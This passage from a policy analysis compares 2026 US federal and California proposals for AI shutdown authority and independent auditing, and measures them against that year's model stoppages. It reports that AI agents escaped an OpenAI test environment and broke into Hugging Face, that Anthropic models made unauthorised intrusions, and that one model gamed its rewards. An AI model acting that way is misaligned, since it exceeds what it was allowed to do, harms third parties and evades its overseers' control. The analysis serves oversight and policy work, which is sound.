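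DHS would probably argue that Congress meant this clause for minor faults. The wording makes that hard to argue, because the "de minimis" limit applies to violations in general, not to technical defects. A court might still refuse to excuse a company that had defied an emergency order.

The clause also sensibly removes a reason to avoid rehearsing, because a company that finds a broken cut-off in a monthly rehearsal can fix it without fear of a fine. But a company that never rehearses gets the same protection, and its 30 days start only when the fault comes to light, perhaps in an emergency. Congress could reward testing by limiting the grace period to faults that a company finds in its own tests.

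The bill also exempts nonpublic information that companies give DHS under it from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. DHS must tell Congress about each order, the company concerned and the reasons, but it doesn't have to include whether the company obeyed.

CISA would also have to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting models down. Auditors could use them as a criterion, including in Illinois, where frameworks must address national standards.

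The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act, which has a House version by Representative Kean. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. The company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In the debate that Anews describes, Kennedy did not mention testing or certifying the switch, or letting an outsider examine it.

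On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He wanted Congress to understand the technology first and feared that an open-ended mandate would affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

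Paul's question matters for any bill that depends on the word "advanced". A cost threshold like the one in H.R. 9917 would exclude most prescription software. But it would not help a doctor whose software runs on a frontier model that someone else has shut down, which could happen under both bills.

According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*, Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect but thought that lawmakers would otherwise never act. Paul's objection blocked only the shortcut, and the bill could still go through committee and a normal vote. The prospects for that were already poor. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported no timetable for a vote on the bill or on two other AI bills.

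### Who decides, what stops, and when

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticise the kill-switch proposals because it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

H.R. 9917 is the clearest about who can decide to stop a model. The company can do so at any time, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can order it to. Kennedy's bill leaves the decision to the company alone, which avoids the risk of a government misusing the power but does nothing about a company that won't stop a profitable model.

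Lieu answers that the government needs "clear authority and process". The June episode is the strongest support for this. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government already has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules on when to use it. Compared with an export order, H.R. 9917 adds a defined trigger, a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and a quick appeal. But the bill does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could avoid it.

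The bill is less clear about what an order would shut down, because an order applies to a "covered technology", which could be one model, a family of models or a product. DHS must consider critical infrastructure when it writes its rule, but the emergency clause does not repeat that requirement. An official who wanted to weigh infrastructure when issuing an order would have to do so as part of judging proportionality.

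The sponsors answer the question of timing with a graduated response. Lieu's office describes government tools that "match the severity of the incident", from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. This helps with how far an order goes, but the threshold for issuing one is still vague. The bill would be tighter if the loss-of-control category required some actual or likely harm.

Other critics doubt that orders would work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against cyber intrusions. He is probably right about fast attacks, given the reporting deadline and the consultations. The case for orders is stronger when a model misbehaves for weeks and its developer hesitates. Thierer also predicted a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard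 and doing no more. That is a serious risk under a rule that sets no shutdown speed and requires no test. But Thierer would prefer that companies compete on safety, and competition works badly for shutdown because customers can't see which company has the better mechanism.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to the US government's failed 1990s plan for an encryption chip that let officials read messages, and argues that mandated switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The comparison is loose, since H.R. 9917 gives officials no way into the system. Still, a single control that stops a model everywhere is an attractive target for attackers, and the bill does not require companies to protect it. A hosted model's developer can already cut off its own servers, so the extra danger would come mainly from linking separate sites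 to one control.

*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, opens with what it treats as a science-fiction scenario, in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. If that happened, H.R. 9917 would offer no backstop like SB 1047's duty on cluster operators, because the bill does not cover a company that only rents out hardware.

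### The FRONTIER Act and its audits

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that they released on 4 June. The draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would have required them to publish a safety framework and submit to audits by "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The audits were meant to identify critical safety incidents, and a developer that failed to report a hazard found by an auditor would have faced a $1 million penalty.

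Licensing auditors would have addressed a complaint about Illinois, where no agency approves them. The trade association NetChoice objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" endangered trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, worried that the measures would be only "words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also supports H.R. 9917, thought going without the outside organisations was the greater risk.

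According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the bill as introduced sorts developers into tiers by size and sets national standards for auditing, risk frameworks, ongoing assessments and incident reports. That summary includes no shutdown requirement, so an auditor would probably check shutdown only if the developer's framework mentioned it, as in Illinois.

The biggest dispute is over preemption, meaning how far a federal law would displace state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

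Broadband Breakfast reports that H.R. 9925 as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. By that description, a state could perhaps still require developers to be able to shut their models down, since shutdown is not on the list, but might not be able to require an outside auditor to check that they can. It is unclear whether the Illinois audits, which start in 2028, would count as new.

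On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would. A state could then require both a shutdown capability and an outside check of it. A week later Trahan had not published the bill text, and Broadband Breakfast questioned whether Obernolte would support the change. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal one, and he is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

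### The White House accord

The only federal measure in effect by December was voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

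The accord could lead to outside audits sooner than Illinois law does. But a company that skips its audit breaks no law, and "safety" is a vague criterion. One company could ask its auditor to measure how long a shutdown takes, while another asked only for a review of how it tests models for dangerous knowledge, and both could claim to have had an external safety audit. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful.

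### Prospects after the midterm elections

All three bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The next Congress should be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and hold a 56 to 44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

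The law firm Crowell & Moring counts mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Democrats would need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, which usually takes 60 votes, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers.

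## California's 2026 proposal for an independently verified shutdown mechanism

In September 2026 Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, told state officials to study a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing checks of the switch by outsiders. In November the officials recommended one, and also recommended letting the state order a shutdown. Neither recommendation is law. So far California has enacted only a system for approving the people who might do the checks.

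### The two laws on outside assessors

SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up state certification for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess AI models and systems for safety risks. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), an IVO must have enough technical expertise to review models objectively, and it can recommend ways to address the risks it finds. The Government Operations Agency, which would have written the audit rules under SB 1047, must publish the approval criteria and application procedure.

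AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These auditors check whether AI systems comply with state law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An IVO is meant to judge how risky a model is, whatever the statutes require. If California had a shutdown duty, a registered auditor could report on whether a developer met it. Without one, an IVO could still test the shutdown mechanism as part of a safety assessment if the developer gave it access.

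Neither law seems to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. After signing both in September, Newsom asked officials that same month to study whether developers should have to use IVOs, which would have been pointless if the laws already required it. AB 1405 covers audits that other statutes require, and SB 53 requires none. California will therefore approve auditors whom frontier developers don't have to hire, whereas Illinois requires audits but doesn't approve the auditors.

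### What Newsom's order asked for

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. It gives instructions to state agencies and, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* pointed out, does not require any company to install a kill switch. It set three deadlines for the Government Operations Agency:

- 16 November 2026, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws;
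- 1 May 2027, to publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs;
- 1 December 2027, to complete the main preparations for the auditor registry.

The agency had to assess whether four possible changes were technically feasible and likely to work. One was to require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an IVO check its efficacy "on an ongoing basis".

This is a more demanding check than the one in SB 1047, whose auditors could have assessed a developer's "steps to comply" by reading documents. To verify efficacy, an IVO would have to find out whether the switch works, which it probably couldn't do unless somebody used the switch. The word "ongoing" also matters because an auditor's opinion soon goes out of date. But the order doesn't specify how often an IVO must verify the switch, so testing once a year might be enough.

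Another possible change was to place "designated" IVOs in developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. An on-site assessor is more likely to hear about a new copy of a model soon after it appears, and could watch any real shutdown. The order does not specify whether the state or the developer would designate the IVOs.

Under a third change, IVOs would verify the safety frameworks and reports that developers already have to file, using standards that an IVO had found adequate. Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO could then decide that a framework is inadequate without a shutdown procedure. However, another IVO could accept a framework without one, and a developer free to choose between them would have a reason to prefer the more lenient IVO.

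The fourth change was to widen the definition of critical safety incidents, which companies must report, to include a range of loss-of-control events.

UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, relaying an Al Jazeera report, quotes two outside views of the order. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thought SB 1047 was more specific about safety because it required safeguards before training began. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute believed the order showed attention to AI risks but no intention of imposing radical restrictions. Hanna's reading fitted the text, which asked only for advice and did not mention a state power to order a shutdown, though the resulting advice did include such a power.

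### What the agency recommended

The agency wrote its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names them as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and professors Rob Reich of Stanford, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins. Newsom released the report on 18 November.

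The agency wants the state to set baseline safety standards and independent organisations to test developers against them during training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. If the state writes this into its standards, a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by leaving shutdown out of its own framework, as it can in Illinois.

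Each company would have to prepare what the Governor's office calls a "verified" protocol for containing risks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that a developer would coordinate its protocol with the cloud companies that host its models, and that the protocol would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access.

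That includes training runs, which H.R. 9917 doesn't mention, and copies that a cloud company's own staff run, which SB 1047 may not have reached. But a protocol is the developer's document, so unless the Legislature also puts a duty on cloud companies, the developer would still depend on its contract to get a partner's copy stopped outside working hours.

Independent technical bodies would test these procedures periodically. Al Bayan reports that the tests should establish that advanced models cannot resist a shutdown or copy their components to other servers. This partly requires testing the model's behaviour, which SB 1047 did not ask auditors to examine in connection with shutdown. Testing behaviour takes different skills from checking whether on-call staff have working credentials, and passing one check does not make up for failing the other. A law that asked only for "verification"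 could let an IVO do whichever check it found easier.

Under the agency's plan, IVOs would need a state licence. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu. Illinois regulators will receive only a redacted report, which may leave out the list of sites and how long each one takes to stop.

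The agency accepts that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, Al Bayan reports, so the proposal would do little about published weights or stolen copies. The main recommendations the Governor's office highlighted also set no time limit for a shutdown. The state would presumably have to put one in its standards. Otherwise, an IVO that times a drill will have nothing to compare the result with.

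### When the state could order a shutdown

The developer would have to contain a problem as soon as it discovered one. According to Al Bayan, the state would step in only in exceptional cases of grave danger, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack, where the company cannot or will not act. UA.News describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.

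An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to withdraw the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

H.R. 9917 would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after a defined incident had occurred. California's proposal would let officials act on a threat before anyone was hurt, when a shutdown is most useful but the evidence is weakest. Officials would also have to judge what the company will do. A company that says it needs six more hours to investigate has not refused to act, but the harm could occur within those six hours.

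The agency would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Faster reporting would help officials notice an emergency in time. Under the current deadline, the state could learn of it two weeks after the company did.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, criticises the California and federal proposals together. It argues that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence, but that this is of little use if nobody knows what evidence justifies a shutdown, who can order it, or whether the procedure has been tested. The complaint about evidence is fair, since "serious risk of loss of human control" could describe many of the incidents of 2026. The complaint about testing applies much better to H.R. 9917, which requires no test before an emergency, than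 to the California proposal.

An order from California would also affect people elsewhere. A developer could block only Californian users, but that would not contain a model that was attacking other companies' computers. To be effective, the order would have to stop the model everywhere, and developers would probably ask a court whether one state can require that. California has the advantage that many of the companies are based there.

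The table separates what California has enacted from what the agency recommended.

| | California law in December 2026 | Recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline |
| Approval of assessors | Certification of IVOs and a registry of auditors, neither yet operating | Licences that the state can revoke |
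| Duty to use assessors | None for frontier developers | Independent testing from training to deployment |
| Ability to shut down | Not required | Developers demonstrate it and outsiders test it |
| State shutdown order | No emergency power | Immediate effect, with court review afterwards |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days for most | Within 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
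| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |

### Reactions, and the route to a law

Most of the published reactions came through the Governor's office, which passed on the favorable ones. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the report "sharp and tightly focused" and singled out its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or act under his existing powers.

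The most important supporter is Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January. He said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to work with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". "Shutdown authority" most naturally means the state's power to order a shutdown. If legislators gave the state that power without requiring developers to demonstrate the mechanism, officials could order a shutdown without knowing whether the developer could carry it out.

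In a CalMatters story carried by Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by progress on issues such as the independent evaluation of models. His quoted statement does not mention the shutdown power. Cuéllar was one of the three experts Newsom appointed after the 2024 veto, so he has worked on this subject for both the state and a developer.

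Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, so in early December there was no bill based on the recommendations. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will not be there to write one because he has won a seat in Congress. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a bill that passed in the summer of 2027 would apply from January 2028. Legislators can avoid this wait by passing an urgency bill with two-thirds of both houses, and laws from a special session take effect 91 days after the session ends. But the criteria for IVOs are not due until 1 May 2027, and organisations then have to apply and be approved. A shutdown duty that began in the spring of 2027 would therefore start with no certified organisation to verify it. Congress could also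 bar states from requiring outside audits.

### Who chooses the auditor

Developers would have chosen their own auditors under SB 1047, and they will do so in Illinois. The California agency suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of having AI companies hire them. It also wants the state to be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that lacks independence or technical expertise.

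The voluntary White House accord, by contrast, puts the deadline for hiring an auditor a month before the deadline for setting the standards the auditor should find in place. On 3 December the signatories promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January, according to a White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

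The case for assigning auditors to developers is that an auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill can lose access by being strict. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. His testimony is useful because it comes from an evaluator, who gains nothing by admitting this. Fear of losing access can affect even an organisation that never charges a fee, so paying auditors from public funds would not remove the pressure if the developer could still decline to invite them back.

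### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of this kind in a different industry. Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor whom the authorities had approved, and the auditor sent its report to the state's pollution regulator.

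Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old rules. The new system differed in four ways:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated a sample of the measurements;
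- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers also had technical staff repeat chimney measurements at plants under the old rules to check the auditors' reports. Under those rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

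Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

The Gujarat auditors had official approval when they filed false readings. Certification can keep out incompetent auditors, but in Gujarat it did not change whom the auditors had to please. On this evidence, SB 813 and AB 1405 will not ensure honest reports by themselves, although AB 1405's independence rules may help.

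The experiment gives weaker support to assignment alone, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. California's agency has suggested assigning auditors but seems to expect developers to keep paying them, since it also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee has little reason to please the developer, even if the developer pays that fee. But if developers could negotiate the fee or delay paying it, they would regain some influence.

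The reform would also be harder to copy in frontier AI, which has perhaps half a dozen large developers and very few organisations able to examine them. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so the regulator could assign auditors at random and no single relationship mattered much. An auditor assigned to an AI developer would know that it was likely to deal with the same developer again, perhaps as a future client or employer. Placing auditors permanently on site, as Newsom's order contemplated, would make them better informed but also more likely to side with the people they see every day.

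The dishonesty may also take a different form. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported wrong readings, which a second measurement exposed. An evaluator such as METR depends on its reputation with the public as well as with developers, so the soft pressure that Saurous described is more likely to affect which questions it asks and how bluntly it writes. Assignment might still help with that, but the improvement would be smaller and harder to measure.

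A second team can measure again how long a developer takes to stop a listed set of servers, just as anyone with the right equipment can check a smokestack reading. Repeating the test cannot show whether the list is complete, because a copy of the model that the developer left off the list will be missing from both tests.

California could adopt the repeat measurements even if there are too few auditors for random assignment to make much difference. The state would need only one other qualified organisation to repeat part of a shutdown test at a site that neither the developer nor the original auditor had chosen. An auditor that expects this check has a reason to report the nine hours a partner actually took, even if it wants the developer to invite it back.

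## The model stoppages of 2026 measured against the bills

Developers stopped a model or paused training at least four times in 2026, before any of these bills could apply. The federal government forced one stoppage, and the companies chose the others, mostly after their models had broken into other people's computers during tests.

### Claude Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning. Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying and failing to persuade Anthropic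 to withdraw the model.

According to an Anthropic source cited by Axios, the government told the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Fortune (2026) reported the same, citing a source familiar with Anthropic. The formal order, which the Commerce Department issued under export-control law, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models late that evening.

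The stop came less than seven hours after the order and less than eleven hours after the call. Neither figure measures how fast Anthropic can shut down a model, because the delay we know about was in the decision, as the company spent much of the day arguing that the problem was too minor to justify a shutdown.

The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not carry out this partial stop and cut everyone off instead. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that developers consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

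All of Anthropic's other models kept running, including Opus 4.8, so customers could switch to those. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company still had to re-enable access on those platforms after the order ended, so the stop had reached them too. It doesn't say whose staff cut off access on each platform or how long that took, the details one would most want about copies at a partner's site.

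The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had tested several other models, some older and weaker, and found that all could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the government stopped a widely used model over a weakness that added almost no danger, though the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had argued against the controls. Anthropic did not object to shutdown orders in principle, and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear process set out in statute.

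### The July attack on Hugging Face

The next stoppage involved a research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. In July OpenAI was testing how well this model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, could attack software. On 8 July agents running on the two models reached the public internet from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that followed, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They broke into its production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July (Fortune, 2026).

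Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's systems, and on 20 July they traced the attack to their own tests.

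OpenAI staff had earlier chances to intervene. According to the company's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a cybersecurity test that was behaving strangely, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. They took the server offline and repaired it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

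After the alert of 19 July, staff soon stopped the tests that were running, and the next day they blocked that type of test from starting at all. Stopping the research model took longer:

- by 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down everything that used that family of models, and had locked down the weights;
- on 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the model and its derivatives;
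- on 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

OpenAI did not explain what was still running on 25 July if the reports of 23 July were correct. The leftover checkpoint is a small example of what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Staff missed a copy for six days after reporting the job done, even though the model had never left OpenAI's control and much of the company was working on the response.

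Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert, and ten more between the alert and the shutdown of the last known copy. The known harm to Hugging Face happened during the first delay, because Hugging Face had ended the attack six days before OpenAI noticed anything. The agents were on the internet for about three days before they broke in, so a shutdown started on 8 July would have prevented the break-in even if it took a day. The second delay did no known harm to Hugging Face, but it could have been serious in another case, since agents were still gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

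Better alarms would have solved only part of the problem, because the staff who answered the alert of 27 June knew which test had caused it and let the test continue. OpenAI's systems now page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In late August the company was still building a way to halt tests across the whole organisation by type, and another to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the claim comes from a test that OpenAI ran on itself after the fact, and staff would still have had to act on the alert.

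OpenAI's public products kept running throughout, including the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its research clusters, OpenAI paused inference for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload which could resume. It kept the research model's weights in restricted storage, so it could still bring the model back.

### Pauses in training and testing

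After the attack, OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some training of Astra, its next flagship, which had played no part in the incident. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, were still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

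OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that Astra might be too capable at cyberattacks to develop further without better safeguards. Its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required it to wait, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

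On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had also broken into real computer systems, all during cybersecurity tests in an outside evaluator's environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests.

Noticing the incidents was again the slow part. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the search that found the three incidents. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests, after the tests had finished. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

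Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test had resumed, with new monitoring that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some high-risk tasks were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software.

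Neither company described any trouble in halting a training run. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Developers have less reason to hesitate before stopping a run if they can resume it from a checkpoint.

### Whether the bills would have applied

The table applies SB 1047, H.R. 9917 and the Illinois audit duty as if all three had been in force in 2026 and the models had met their size thresholds.

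| Stoppage | SB 1047 | H.R. 9917 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic must be able to stop it; the state needs a court to order it | Duty doubtful for a model with no revenue the year before; no incident to justify an order | Audited only if Anthropic's framework mentions shutdown |
| OpenAI's research model | OpenAI must be able to stop the model, its training and its derivatives | No duty, because OpenAI didn't offer it to anyone; an order is doubtful | Audit covers the framework's rules on internal use |
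| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI must be able to halt training | Does not mention training | Audit covers the promise to wait for safeguards |
| Anthropic's pauses | Anthropic must be able to halt training and stop unreleased models | Excludes structured testing; does not mention training | Audit covers the framework's rules on internal use and outside assessors |

SB 1047 fits the July attack best. Its definition of a full shutdown covered training, the model and its derivatives, almost exactly what OpenAI stopped between 20 and 29 July. A developer preparing to meet the shutdown requirement would have needed an inventory of checkpoints, and might have found the last checkpoint sooner. A court would have had to decide whether ten days counted as "promptly".

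But a duty to be able to shut a model down would not have helped during the eight days when nobody knew there was anything to stop. The bill's requirement that developers write down in detail the conditions for a full shutdown was more useful here. If OpenAI had listed agents acting outside their test environment as a condition, the staff on call on 27 June would have had a written rule to follow. OpenAI could equally have listed only much worse events, however, and the staff would then have given the same advice.

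H.R. 9917 covers systems that a company offers to others, so it would have required OpenAI to be able to shut down GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

An emergency order might not have been available either, because the bill's exception for testing is unclear. If the Department of Homeland Security had read the exception as allowing an order, it could have ordered OpenAI to shut down the research model on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. OpenAI might well have reported on 23 July that it had complied, six days before it found the remaining checkpoint. The department would then have had to verify that report, and how useful its check was would have depended on whether it searched for copies or only looked at the ones OpenAI had named.

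Fable 5 might not have met the bill's revenue test, because it was released three days before the order and had no revenue in 2025.

The Illinois audit would have applied most directly to Astra. OpenAI had promised in its framework to wait for adequate safeguards, and an auditor could have checked whether it held back the training it claimed to have held back. In the July case, an auditor could have compared the decision of 27 June with whatever the framework required for models that get around oversight in internal use. An auditor would have examined the late discovery of the last checkpoint only if OpenAI had made a promise about shutdown.

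### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the July attack. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

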